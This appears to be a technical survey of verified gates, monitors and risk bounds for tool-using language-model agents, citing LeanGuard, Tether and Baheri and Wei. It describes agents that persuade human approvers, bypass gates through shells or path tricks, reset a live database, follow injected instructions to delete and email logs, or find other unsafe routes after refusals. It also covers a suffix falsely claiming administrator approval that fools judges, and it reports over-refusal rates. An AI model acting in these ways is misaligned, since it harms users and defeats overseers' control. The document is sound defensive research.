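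Metere calculates a limit of log₂(11), or about 3.5 bits, per tool call for an agent with ten capabilities. The calculation counts only which capability the agent uses, not the contents of the call, and the text of one permitted email can carry thousands of bits.

Covert channels weaken limits on actions much less than limits on information flow. Two agents that secretly exchange signals still can't delete a database if neither of them, nor any program they can influence, has the right to delete it. An authority invariant can therefore rule out unauthorized changes even when it can't rule out leaks.

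### People who act for the agent

An agent that can only send messages can still ask an administrator to delete the database. If the administrator agrees, the deletion comes from the administrator's account, and every statement about the agent's own permissions remains true. Approval steps have the same weakness. PORTICO accepts a person's approval as grounds for granting a new permission, so an agent that persuades the approver gets the permission without breaking the rules.

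One could add people to the take-grant graph and connect the agent to everyone who reads its messages. Since the analysis assumes that everyone may cooperate, it would count the agent as having all its readers' authority, and hardly any useful agent would pass. Any milder assumption requires an estimate of how easily people can be persuaded. The alternative is to limit people's authority too. If the database service accepts a deletion only when two administrators have approved it separately, the guarantee holds if the agent persuades one of them, but not if it persuades both.

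## Can a verified gate hold an invariant whatever a language model proposes?

A limit on an agent's authority holds only if the program that enforces it is correct. Engineers can prove the program correct without knowing anything about the language model. They assume the model may return any action, then show that the surrounding code preserves the invariant for each one.

In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, a programmer does this by declaring a function that returns an action and giving it no body. This declaration gives the verifier only the result's type, so it has to check the rest of the code for every value of that type.

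Suppose the payment agent's actions have the type "pay a dollars, where a is an integer". The gate approves a payment if s + r + a ≤ 1,000, where s is the money already paid and r is the money approved but not yet sent. The inductive invariant is "s + r ≤ 1,000 and r ≥ 0". The verifier would reject this gate because a could be −500. If s and r start at zero, a request to pay −500 dollars passes and sets r to −500. A request for 1,500 dollars then passes, since 0 − 500 + 1,500 = 1,000. If the bank ignores the negative payment and sends the other, the agent exceeds its 1,000-dollar cap. A tester might never think of a negative payment, but the proof can't succeed until somebody adds the condition a > 0.

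### Matching a program to a simpler one

Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, applied this method to an agent framework, the software that passes a model's output to tools and returns the results. Their proof uses two transition systems. The abstract one is a short description of how the framework should behave at its boundary with the outside world. The concrete one follows the framework's actual loop, with all its variables. In both, an outside effect such as reading a file appears as an event, and a rejected action produces an event with no effect. The proof has to establish three things:

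1. The two starting states match.
2. If two states match and the concrete system takes a step on some action, the abstract system can take a step on the same action, with a matching event and a matching next state.
3. If the abstract step obeys the policy, so does the concrete step.

Whatever sequence of actions a model produces, some abstract run uses exactly the same actions. This follows by induction, because the starting states match and each concrete step has an abstract counterpart. Another induction shows that every abstract run obeys the policy, so by condition 3 the concrete run obeys it too. The match between states is an inductive invariant of the concrete and abstract systems together, as it is in the seL4 proof. This argument depends only on the model producing a sequence of actions, so it applies unchanged to a more capable model.

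### PocketFlow

Moon and Varshney tried the method on PocketFlow, an open-source framework of about 100 lines, with an interface that offers four types of action. They proved three invariants:

- The agent reads only files under its workspace folder.
- It calls only tools on an approved list.
- It takes no more than a fixed number of steps.

A pipeline of language models wrote the specifications and proofs. The researchers ran it four times on two small agents, one that reads files and one that retrieves documents to answer questions. Dafny accepted every final proof, taking 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path between two parts of an agent's workflow. It then translated the verified code into Python.

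These invariants describe the form of a call, which can differ from its effect. The theorem's file rule requires the text of each path to start with the name of the workspace folder. The path "/work/../private/key" starts with "/work", but ".." means "go up one folder", so the path leads outside the workspace. Unless other code resolves such paths first, the agent could read a private key without violating the invariant.

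### Specifications that rule nothing out

A specification written by a language model might merely describe what the code already does, so the pipeline normally hid the code while the model wrote the safety property. The specification then had to be valid Dafny, and the proof had to fail both when the pipeline removed most of the inductive invariant and when a model inserted a plausible mistake.

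The document agent exposed a gap in these checks. It keeps a list of the documents it has read and may add only documents that its owner allows. The pipeline's template had no such list, but it had a list of tool calls and a rule that every call on it must be approved. With the code hidden, the model used the list of tool calls to represent documents. The list's name was misleading, but the rule still restricted which documents the agent could read.

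Moon and Varshney also ran the pipeline with the code visible. The model now correctly distinguished documents from tool calls, so its specification left the list of tool calls empty at every step. "Every tool call on the list is approved" is true of an empty list, whatever documents the agent reads. The specification passed all three checks, and Dafny accepted the proof.

The xv6 theorem about power failures was also vacuous at first, meaning that it was true only because it applied to nothing. Moon and Varshney had checked whether the proof depended on its invariant, but not whether each clause of the safety property ever applied to anything. They propose also checking that the system can reach a state in which the list is not empty.

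### Does every effect pass through the gate?

The theorem covers only effects that pass through the effect boundary, the interface between the agent and the outside world. To apply it to a deployed agent, Moon and Varshney have to assume that no effect bypasses this boundary.

In Python this assumption is easy to break, because any tool's code can open a file or a network connection by itself. For example, an approved document converter might download a missing font, and no event in the model would represent the download. Flaws in the operating system can also let code bypass the gate. Moon and Varshney cite Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw that lets a program gain extra privileges. It had existed for nearly a decade when researchers disclosed it in April 2026.

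They therefore recommend running the framework inside a sandbox. If the agent's process has no network access and can communicate only with the gate, engineers have to trust the sandbox but no longer have to inspect every library for hidden effects. A kernel such as seL4 could supply part of the proof that the sandbox works, since its integrity theorem limits what each program can change.

In *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a gate that uses an SMT solver to reject actions that would break a fixed set of rules. They treat the model as an adversary that knows all the rules and can split a forbidden transfer into small steps, but they too explicitly assume that it can neither bypass the gate nor alter the rules. In their money-transfer test, no attack succeeded and the core calculation took 0.44 milliseconds on average.

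This assumption limits Moon and Varshney's claim that the guarantee does not weaken as models improve. A more capable model can't invalidate the induction, but it may be better at finding a flaw in the sandbox.

### When one permitted action is a shell command

Suppose the approved list includes a tool called "run", which passes any text to the operating system's shell. If the agent uses it to delete the customer database, the invariant "the agent calls only approved tools" still holds, because "run" is approved. Moon and Varshney acknowledge that a general shell reduces the guarantee to whatever the shell guarantees. They advise designers to offer a few narrow actions instead, but a coding agent that couldn't run programs would be of little use.

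Tether, the system that runs each command on a temporary copy of the files, instead translates the command's operating-system calls into 11 abstract actions, such as reading, copying and uploading. The policy and the proofs refer only to these actions, so neither depends on interpreting the command's text.

Tether labels data as Public, Internal, Sensitive or Secret, in rising order. It also keeps a context label, which is the highest label of anything the agent has read. One invariant is that the context label never rises above Sensitive. The step test has 11 cases, one for each abstract action:

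- Nine of the actions leave the context label unchanged.
- Reading a file or receiving data from the network sets it to the higher of its present value and the source's label. The policy forbids both actions if the source is Secret, so the higher of the two is at most Sensitive.

If an agent's context label starts at Sensitive or below, it therefore stays there through any number of actions. Sistla and colleagues used the proof assistant Lean to prove this and six other invariants for a policy with 24 rules. One of those six is that Secret data never reaches a host outside the local network. Proving it also requires proving that labels follow the data from file to file.

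None of these proofs covers the translation from operating-system calls to abstract actions. If the translation misses a copy, the new file keeps a harmless label and the agent may upload it. Sistla and colleagues tested the translation by generating random chains of file operations, carrying them out in many different ways, and comparing Tether's decisions with the correct ones. They also had a language model try to defeat the system, and 40% of its attacks on the first version succeeded. The researchers found faults that a proof about abstract actions could not have revealed, such as a failure to track hard links, which give one file several names. After two rounds of repairs, no attack succeeded.

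Tether stopped all 344 attacks within its scope on the coding benchmarks. Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a language model reviews each command, stopped 91.6% of them and blocked 9.7% of the harmless runs, compared with 4.7% for Tether. The comparison favors Tether in two ways. The researchers included only runs whose actions Tether could trace, and they had refined its policy on runs from the same benchmarks, so it might block more harmless work elsewhere. Of the excluded runs, they estimate that 28.2% in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other would require someone to judge the content. For example, an agent that inserts malicious code into a file it is allowed to edit breaks no rule about where data goes.

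### What a gate can enforce in principle

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider proved that a monitor that watches a program's steps and stops the program before a violation can enforce only safety properties. The monitor sees only the part of one run that has already happened, so it can't enforce a rule that depends on other possible runs or on the future.

Limits on who may open a file are safety properties. A monitor can't enforce noninterference exactly, because it isn't a safety property, but it can enforce a stricter rule that implies it, such as Tether's cautious tracking of labels. "Nobody waits forever for the printer" isn't a safety property either, since any wait might still end, but "nobody waits more than ten minutes" is. A monitor may be unable to enforce even the ten-minute limit, because time keeps passing after it stops a program.

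Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, studies gates that must decide before an irreversible action takes place. He requires that a gate never let a violation through and that it leave every acceptable sequence of requests unchanged. Without the second requirement, a gate that blocks everything would count as a success. Ray proves that a gate can meet both requirements exactly when the policy is a safety property and the gate can recognize which histories are still acceptable.

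One direction of the proof constructs a gate that tracks the history so far and blocks any action that would make that history unacceptable. For the other direction, suppose the policy is not a safety property. Then some endless run breaks the policy even though every finite beginning of it could still continue acceptably. The gate has to allow each action in this run, because the requests so far might be the beginning of an acceptable run. It therefore allows the whole run, which violates the policy.

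A gate can't enforce the policy "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" by allowing or blocking each payment when the agent requests it. The gate can't reject a request as a violation, because a confirmation might still follow. But if it allows the payment and no confirmation comes, it can't undo the payment. Theorists have studied monitors that can hold an action and release it later, and such a monitor could hold the payment until the confirmation arrives. That doesn't help if the confirmation is the supplier's receipt, which arrives only after the payment. A firm could instead adopt the rule "no new payment until the last one is confirmed". This is a safety property, and a gate that enforces it leaves at most one payment unconfirmed.

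Analyzing a policy can be harder than enforcing it. The PocketFlow specification was vacuous, so it would be useful to check whether a given rule can ever block anything. Ray proves that no algorithm can do this for every policy if policies may use two counters that go up and down and can be tested for zero. Minsky showed that programs with two such counters can simulate any computer. Such a program becomes a policy if each "tick" action carries out one instruction and the policy forbids the tick that would end the program. The policy then forbids something exactly when the program eventually halts. A gate can still enforce this policy easily by following the program one instruction at a time.

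The question becomes decidable for policies whose counters can only rise and whose rules can compare only a single counter, or a counter plus the requested amount, with a constant. If the constant is 1,000, all values above 1,000 have the same effect, so the analysis needs only the values 0 to 1,000 and one more that stands for anything higher. When each recipient has a separate cap, the analysis needs to consider only one recipient, because if a run breaks one recipient's cap, the actions involving that recipient break it on their own. Ray shows that the problem is then in PSPACE, as is deciding whether a circuit can reach a bad state.

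The class includes spending caps, quotas and "send nothing after the user revokes access". It also includes daily caps if a trusted clock supplies the date. The payment gate's r falls whenever a payment settles, so a policy that tracks r separately is outside the class. If approved payments are never canceled, the gate can instead track the total approved, s + r, which never falls, and the policy is then in the class.

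### LeanGuard on customer-service tasks

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LeanGuard*, measured how a verified gate affects the number of tasks an agent completes. LeanGuard's policies can refer to earlier events, so a rule can allow an agent to exchange an item only if the customer has already confirmed that exact exchange. If the gate lacks data that a rule needs, it denies the call. The researchers proved in Lean that, for every possible history, the program that evaluates the rules agrees with a separate definition of what the rules mean. The agent can therefore never carry out a forbidden call, provided that the gate receives accurate facts and every call that matters passes through it.

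They tested LeanGuard on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for a shop, an airline and a telecom company, with 45 rules and five Qwen models. Each condition included 1,390 conversations:

| Condition | Forbidden calls carried out | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | at least 33 | 72.7% |
| Gate, refusal without a reason | 0 | 68.9% |
| Gate, refusal with the broken rule and a hint | 0 | 70.9% |

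The theorem guarantees the zeros, so the informative numbers are in the last column. Refusals without a reason lowered the completion rate by a statistically significant 3.8 percentage points. When refusals included reasons and hints, the drop was 1.8 points, which was not significant. The 33 forbidden calls occurred in 28 conversations, about 2% of the total, so the gate prevented a fairly rare problem.

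The gate reduced task completion far more in a second test, on a benchmark of attacks called DTap, where it granted no permission to change anything. The share of direct prompt injections that succeeded fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the completion rate for ordinary tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. In the telecom tasks, which rarely require changes, the completion rate stayed at about 75%, while the success rate of direct prompt injections fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. LeanGuard also blocked general shell commands because it had no model of their effects.

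Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) review 38 studies in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* and highlight a much worse result on an earlier version of the customer-service benchmark. Monitors blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and safely, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues call this the verifier tax, note that it rests on a single study, and give it, like most of their main claims, their lowest certainty rating. LeanGuard's much smaller losses suggest that the effect depends heavily on the models, the policy and how the gate refuses actions.

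A gate could also propose an acceptable alternative, as a safety filter does. After the τ²-bench runs, Sankar and colleagues took 252 refused calls whose only fault was a wrong value and searched for a small change that would satisfy the policy. They found one for 88 of the calls, with a proof, in a median of 2 milliseconds. In 64 cases, the change sent a refund to the customer's original payment method. The agents never received these suggestions, so the effect on completed tasks is unknown.

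### What the gate is told

Somebody has to translate a written policy into formal rules before a gate can enforce it. LeanGuard's researchers formalized only the rules that a gate on tool calls could enforce. A language model drafted the formal versions and people corrected them. The corrections matter because only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning on one benchmark, according to Dantas and colleagues.

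The gate also needs facts about the current situation. LeanGuard can read an order's status from the shop's database, but a customer's consent has to come from a conversation. In the τ²-bench tests, a language model simulated the screen on which customers confirm a change, and it sometimes recorded the confirmation incorrectly. A false record can satisfy the rule and let through a call that the customer never approved. The theorem still holds, because it covers only what the gate does with the record.

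Some harm never reaches the gate because it comes from what the agent tells the user. In LeanGuard's customer-service and travel tests, attacks of this kind succeeded in 30.2% of conversations with the gate and 41.0% without it. In the medical tests, some attacks led the agent to give a wrong diagnosis or ignore an allergy, which it could do without calling a tool. Engineers could send every reply through the gate as another type of action, but the gate would then need a rule that separates wrong diagnoses from right ones, and nobody can write that rule as exactly as a spending cap.

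## What can be guaranteed when "unsafe" must be judged or estimated?

A correctly written gate can always determine whether a file path lies inside a folder by following the path. Determining whether an email reveals private information is harder. "The woman in flat 3 has stopped her chemotherapy" contains no name, number or address, but her neighbors would know who she is. Nobody can write an exact rule that separates such messages from harmless ones, so the gate has to rely on a judge, usually another language model, which gives each message a risk score and is sometimes wrong.

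The gate can still maintain an invariant. If it blocks every email with a score of 0.5 or more, then "no email with a score of 0.5 or more has gone out" stays true forever, whatever the agent proposes. But the invariant is about scores, so an email that the judge scores too low can reveal a secret without violating it. How well the gate protects secrets therefore depends on the judge's accuracy. If the judge misses 2% of emails that reveal secrets and the agent tries to send 100 of them, about two will get out.

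### Setting the threshold

A lower threshold misses fewer violations but blocks more harmless actions. Ray sets the threshold from examples, using the same conformal argument used to set margins in safety filters. Suppose a firm has scores for 99 known violations and wants to miss at most 5% of future ones. It sets the threshold at the fifth-lowest score. If the next violation is exchangeable with the 99, the chance that its score falls below the threshold is at most 5%. With fewer than 19 examples, even the lowest score is too high a threshold for a 5% target, so the gate has to block everything.

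Ray tested 23 judges on 132 short instructions from the AgentDojo benchmark, of which 97 were ordinary user requests and 35 were attackers' goals. He repeatedly set the threshold on one half of the instructions and tested it on the other. At the 5% target, every judge's threshold blocked every instruction. This was due more to the small sample than to the quality of the judges, since each half contained only 17 or 18 attacks. At a 10% target, a judge based on Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of the attacks but blocked 78% of the ordinary requests. The judges had some ability to tell the two apart, since in pairs of one attack and one ordinary request they rated the attack as riskier 66% to 86% of the time, depending on the judge.

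The instructions came without context, and the same action can be right or wrong depending on who asked for it. In another test, Ray gave judges pairs of identical tool calls, one following an instruction from the user and the other following an instruction in text that a tool had returned. Counting ties as half, a judge with 7 billion parameters rated the unauthorized call as riskier in 97% of pairs, while one with 3 billion did so in 56%, barely better than chance.

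A 5% miss rate for single actions also doesn't keep the risk for a whole run at 5%. The simplest way to keep the risk of a 20-step run below 5% is to divide that target by the number of steps. This allows a miss rate of 0.25% per step, which requires at least 399 known violations. Ray notes that a firm can avoid this division if it has whole runs to calibrate on.

The argument fails if attackers change their wording after the firm sets the threshold, because new violations are then no longer exchangeable with the old ones. Ray added a short suffix to each of the 35 attacks, claiming that an administrator had already approved the action. With the threshold fixed at 0.5, the share of missed attacks rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges (from 23% to 80% for Gemma), and the results for the other three were inconclusive. A firm could set a stricter threshold to allow for rewording,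 but it would need to know the largest effect any rewording could have, and Ray leaves open how to establish that.

### What the agent does after a refusal

Ray also used judges to gate a working agent's tool calls on 949 AgentDojo tasks, each with an attack hidden in the data the agent would read. A strict gate reduced the number of successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it blocked 78% of all tool calls, and the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. In the largest group of tasks, no attack succeeded with or without the gate, yet the gate blocked 85% of calls and cut the completion rate from 26.4% to 16.3%. With a lighter gate, which blocked 12% of calls, 30 attacks succeeded. The reduction from 45 was not statistically significant across the groups.

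Blocking a call changes what the agent does next. The refusal becomes part of the transcript, and the agent may look for another route, read a different file or follow an injected instruction it had previously ignored. Ray reran 389 of the tasks and compared the results with and without a gate. With the strict gate, 34 attacks succeeded only when the gate was absent, and 5 succeeded only when it was present. For the lighter gate, the numbers were 29 and 22. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, since two ungated runs of the same 389 tasks had 45 and 38 successful attacks.

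A judge's record on a fixed list of actions is therefore a poor guide to how well it will protect an agent. The Gemma judge was among the better ones on the 132 instructions, but when Ray used it to gate the agent's actions at three thresholds, none significantly reduced attacks. He also proves that no amount of data from ungated runs can determine how well a gate will work. Two agents can behave identically and receive identical scores without a gate, yet after a first refusal one stops and the other proposes a new violation.

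A gate can block fewer acceptable proposals under the same limit on risk if it keeps a record of the proposals it has blocked. In a small model that Ray solved exactly, the agent makes a second proposal whenever the gate blocks the first. The second proposal gets the same score whatever the first one scored, but it is a violation 60% of the time if the first score was high and 2% if it was low. With the risk of harm limited to 5%, a gate that records the first score blocks an average of 0.55 acceptable proposals per run, compared with 0.86 for a gate that uses only the current score and the step number.

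### A risk bound for every possible agent

*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) calculates the risk for the worst agent that a shield permits. The result also covers every other permitted agent, so the method doesn't need to predict how an agent will react to a refusal.

One of Baheri and Wei's test systems is a simulated file store with a protected production folder. A transcript can grow without limit, so they reduce it to four true-or-false facts: whether the agent is in the protected folder, whether it has write permission, whether it has confirmation for the change, and whether it has issued a destructive call. This technique, called predicate abstraction, yields 16 states here. The agent can read, change permissions, write, delete, send or halt. Halting hands the task to a person, which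 Baheri and Wei assume is always safe.

The calculation has four steps:

1. For each state and action, count how often each next state followed in the logs.
2. Work out how far these frequencies could be from the true probabilities.
3. Work backward from harm. Let V₀ be 1 in unsafe states and 0 elsewhere. Vₖ(s), the worst-case chance of harm within k steps from state s, is the largest expected value of Vₖ₋₁ that any permitted action can produce under any probabilities consistent with the logs.
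4. If the risk at the start, for the full length of the task, exceeds a chosen budget, forbid one more action in one of the states and repeat step 3. The procedure prefers to forbid actions that the task doesn't need.

For step 2, suppose there are n observations of an action in a given state, m possible next states, and R such pairs of state and action. With confidence 1 − δ for all pairs together, the frequencies differ from the true probabilities by a total of at most

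√((2/n) · ln((2ᵐ − 2)R/δ)).

With n = 4,000, m = 2, R = 100 and δ = 0.05, this is 0.064. If one probability is too high, the other is too low by the same amount, so neither is off by more than 0.032. If a call misfired in 12% of the logged cases, the calculation allows for a misfire rate of up to 15.2%. The engineer has to choose n before looking at the logs, because an agent's earlier results affect which actions it tries again, and so how often each one appears.

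If the logs contain too few examples of an action, the calculation assumes that the action could lead to any outcome on an engineer's list, with any probability. Logs of normal work seldom contain disasters. Baheri and Wei logged 4,000 runs of a careful scripted agent that never did anything dangerous. A shield that treated the logged frequencies as the true probabilities assigned zero probability to harm that was absent from the logs, so it forbade nothing, and an adversarial agent then caused harm in every trial. Their own shield forbade 4.2% of the state-action pairs, and the adversary caused no harm. An engineer still has to list everything each call can do. This method would not have stopped the coding agent that reset a live database if nobody had listed "clears the database" as a possible outcome of the comparison command.

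Baheri and Wei could check the bound in a second test system, a grid of 49 cells, because its true probabilities were known. With a risk budget of 10%, the shield's certified risk was 7.2% and its exact worst-case risk was 0.9%. When they repeated the procedure with 100 independent sets of logs, the true risk was below the certified risk every time. The drawback of this caution is that the shield forbade about half of all state-action pairs.

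They then returned to the file store and put seven controllers behind a single shield, built from the scripted agent's logs. The controllers were the scripted agent and three sizes of the language model Qwen2.5, each at two randomness settings. Each controller ran 150 episodes of up to ten executed calls. In 39 of the 150, the first file the agent read contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and email them out. With the shield, none of the 1,050 episodes ended in harm. Without it, the share of episodes that ended in harm ranged from zero to 84.7%, depending on the controller. The table gives the results for five of the seven controllers.

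| Controller | Harmful without shield | Task success without shield | Task success with shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agent | 0.0% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, not random | 70.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, not random | 78.7% | 3.3% | 38.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, not random | 20.7% | 55.3% | 55.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, random | 21.3% | 59.3% | 59.3% |

The theorem predicts few or no harmful episodes, so the success rates are more informative. The largest model caused harm only when attacked, and the shield stopped those attacks without reducing its success rate. The 3B model tended to change permissions before getting confirmation. When the shield blocked this and prompted the model again, it often got the confirmation, so refusals helped it finish. The smallest model kept proposing the same forbidden action and never finished a task.

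### What the bound depends on

The bound covers a fixed number of steps and restarts with each task, so a company that runs 20 tasks a day with a 5% risk budget for each can't rule out harm on the first day. The bound becomes uninformative if the agent runs for long enough, as do the stochastic barrier bounds for machines with steady noise.

The bound also assumes that the chosen facts capture everything in the history that affects what happens next. If they leave something out, two situations that look the same can carry different risks, and the logged frequencies average those risks together. Baheri and Wei test for this by checking whether the next state depends on the previous state as well as the current one. When they removed the fact about confirmation, the test detected a problem in 4 of the 7 cases with enough data. With all four facts, it found none in 15 cases. Passing this test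 doesn't prove that the facts are sufficient, because it can't detect dependence on states before the previous one or on anything in the transcript that the facts don't record.

Engineers can add an allowance to the bound for history that the state leaves out. If the rest of the transcript can change the next-state probabilities in a given state by at most η in total, the bound rises by at most Tη/2 over T steps. With η = 0.02 and ten steps, the allowance is 10 percentage points. Engineers can't prove from the logs that η is small enough, so they have to assume it.

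A further assumption is that the environment responds to an action the same way whichever agent takes it. This is reasonable for a file system, but less so when a person gives the confirmation. In the simulation, each attempt to get confirmation succeeds half the time. A more persuasive model might get confirmation from a real administrator nearly every time, even when the administrator should refuse, and the old logs would no longer apply.

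*ProbGuard* (2025) had already used predicate abstraction to predict risk while an agent runs. It estimates the probabilities of moving between abstract states from recorded runs, so these probabilities reflect both the agent's choices and the environment's responses. Baheri and Wei separate the two, so their bound still applies when someone replaces the model.

### Combining uncertain facts

The simulated file store records exactly whether the agent has confirmation. Other facts, such as whether a file contains personal data, come from detectors with known error rates. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) shows how to combine such facts without assuming that the detectors' errors are independent.

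In their example, an agent removes personal data from one file, merges the result with a second file and emails it to a supplier. The first file is sensitive with probability 0.9, the removal tool fails with probability 0.1, and the second file is sensitive with probability 0.2. If these are independent, the chance of a leak is 27.2%. But the tool might fail on the kind of data in the first file, and the second file might be sensitive only when the first file doesn't leak. The chance of a leak would then be 0.1 + 0.2 = 30%. A gate that blocks at 30% would stop the email if its estimate allowed for this dependence, but would let it through if the estimate was based on independence. Running the removal tool twice seems to reduce its failure rate from 10% to 1%, but if it misses the same data both times, the rate is still 10%.

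Finding the exact worst-case risk requires considering every combination of facts, and the number of combinations doubles with each new fact. Solko-Breslin and colleagues use a simpler calculation that tracks only pairs of facts. It can overestimate the worst-case risk but never underestimates it. In a test on 197 sequences of shell commands with a 20% risk limit, it caught every action whose worst-case risk was above the limit and blocked no others, taking 0.22 seconds on average. A method that assumed independence caught 60% of those actions. The test used randomly generated error rates, so it measures how well the method combines probabilities, not how well real detectors find personal data.

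The error rates come from testing, and the method assumes that attackers can't raise them, but Ray's suffix did so for most of the judges he tested. The bound can also climb to 100% on long runs. For example, if an agent merges 50 files that each have a 2% chance of being sensitive, and nothing is known about how they are related, the worst-case probability that the result is sensitive is 100%. The gate would then have to block it or ask a person.

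### Barriers on text and internal states

A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens. In *CBF-LLM*, Miyaoka and Inoue (2024) treat the text so far as the state of a system and each token as a step. A second model scores how acceptable the text is, and the score serves as the control barrier function. The filter intervenes when a likely next token would lower the score too fast, much as a safety filter slows a cart near a wall. They tested it with Llama 3 as the writer and RoBERTa, a smaller model, as the judge, and report that it achieved the desired text with fewer interventions. In a later version, *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models* (2025), they note that the filter works without retraining the language model.

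If the filter always has an acceptable token to choose, the score never falls below zero, however long the text becomes. This is an invariant, but like the one for emails, it applies only to the judge's scores.

Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Barrier Steering*, place the barrier inside the language model. As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers called a hidden state. They collected hidden states from safe and harmful responses and trained small neural networks to separate them. These networks serve as barrier functions, with positive values for safe states and negative values for unsafe ones. When a hidden state violates the barrier condition, the method replaces it with the nearest one that satisfies the condition, which takes 2.4 milliseconds per token.

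They tested the method on four fairly small models, using nine standard attack methods and one adaptive attack designed to defeat defended models:

| Model | Standard attacks that succeeded | Adaptive attacks that succeeded | Math problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% → 0.0% | 70% → 53% | 74.2% → 73.7% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% → 0.8% | 74% → 20% | 64.2% → 62.6% |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1% → 1.3% | 72% → 2% | 20.9% → 20.9% |
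| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% → 0.7% | 62% → 25% | 24.9% → 13.0% |

The barriers were trained on all nine standard attack methods but not on the adaptive attack, which still succeeded about half the time on Gemma. Stronger steering reduced the adaptive attack's success rate on the Qwen model to about 3%, but the model then refused 77% of harmless requests in a test of excessive caution, up from 28%. Its score on a general knowledge test fell from 56% to 38%.

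Tran and colleagues prove that their correction satisfies the barrier condition, but they give three reasons why this doesn't guarantee safe text in the worst case. First, the learned barrier may not match what people mean by "unsafe", because the training data labels every token of a harmful response "unsafe", even the harmless ones. Second, the theorem is about hidden states, and a hidden state that the barrier classifies as safe can still lead to harmful words. Third, the theorem assumes that the hidden state moves smoothly over one short step, but in practice the next hidden state depends on which token the model randomly samples.

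A stronger theorem exists for an idealized language model. In *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue*, Silvestre, Abella and Tabuada (2025) describe the model with differential equations and let a controller adjust only the first token. According to the survey *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026), they prove that under mild assumptions a toxicity classifier is then a control barrier function for almost every choice of the model's weights.

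Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, extend this approach to keep the toxicity score a set distance below its limit. They note that their equations describe continuous motion and leave out real models' separate layers and random choice of tokens. The proof also allows corrections of unlimited size. "Almost every choice of weights" applies to one state at a time, and different states may have different exceptions, so engineers would have to check a particular model over the whole region in which it operates. None of 150 simulated runs with only two tokens crossed the toxicity limit, but 1.3% came closer than the proven margin allows. This is probably because the simulation updated its corrections at intervals, while the proof assumes continuous updates. Singh and colleagues make no claims about deployed models.

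*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) formally bounds the probability that an actual model produces a response that a given judge labels harmful. Each bound applies to one fixed prompt, but an agent's prompt changes with every file or web page it reads.

### Which of these are invariants?

The gate that blocks high-scoring emails and the filter on tokens both maintain invariants for any number of steps, but those invariants cover only a judge's scores. The theorems about idealized language models also establish invariants, but for equations that differ from any deployed model. Baheri and Wei's certificates and Ray's calibrated thresholds limit the probability of harm over a run of fixed length if their assumptions hold. Solko-Breslin and colleagues' method limits the probability that a proposed action breaks the policy, given what the agent has done so far.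 Barrier steering and the gates in Ray's runs with a working agent are tested heuristics, as is *RBCBF*, which goes back to an earlier point in the text when risk builds up.

A risk bound can become an invariant if it is exactly zero. In the simulated file store, the shortest path to harm passes through each of the 16 abstract states at most once, so it has at most 16 steps. If the worst-case risk over 16 steps is zero, no permitted path leads to harm, and the agent can run forever safely. Baheri and Wei report a certified risk of 0.00, but only for ten steps. A zero over 16 steps would guarantee safety only if the four facts and the lists of possible outcomes were right.

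Ray recommends using exact rules wherever a program can check the facts, and judges only for the rest. An exact rule can also limit the harm from a judge's mistakes. If a gate allows at most five emails a day to people outside the company, then at most five revealing emails can reach them each day, even if the judge misses every violation.

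## In which fields are models good enough to gate an AI's actions?

Some industries were using exact rules, and programs that check the facts, long before AI agents existed. A railway signaling system won't give two trains the same stretch of track, however hard the dispatcher presses the button. Replacing the dispatcher with a language model wouldn't weaken that rule. Whether other fields can have a gate this good depends on five conditions:

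1. The gate can observe every part of the state that matters for safety.
2. The model's predictions are wrong by no more than a known amount.
3. Engineers can define harm in terms of the model's variables.
4. Every action that could cause harm passes through the gate.
5. From every state the gate allows, some fallback action keeps the system safe.

Each condition supports part of the proof. Without observation, nobody knows whether the present state satisfies the invariant. The step test applies to real steps only if the model's error is bounded and the steps go through the gate. An invariant rules out harm only if someone has defined harm. Without a fallback, the system may reach a state where every action the gate could permit is dangerous.

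### Collisions in the air

Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground after passing out or losing their sense of direction. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain. When the aircraft has almost no room left to avoid the ground, the system takes over, rolls it level and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity.

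The invariant is that a pull-up started now would clear the ground. Suppose an F-16 is diving at 30 degrees and 250 meters per second. The pull-up bends its path into a circle with a radius of about 1,600 meters, and the aircraft loses about 210 meters of height before it levels out. If it first needs a second to roll level, it loses another 125 meters, so at 300 meters above flat ground it is intact but can no longer avoid a crash.

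Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with saving 13 pilots in 12 incidents. The system intervenes late by design, since one of the requirements Air Combat Command lists is that it act only when a collision would otherwise occur. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology* says the system relies on GPS and a digital terrain database. It therefore assumes that the aircraft's position is right and that the database includes whatever stands on the ground.

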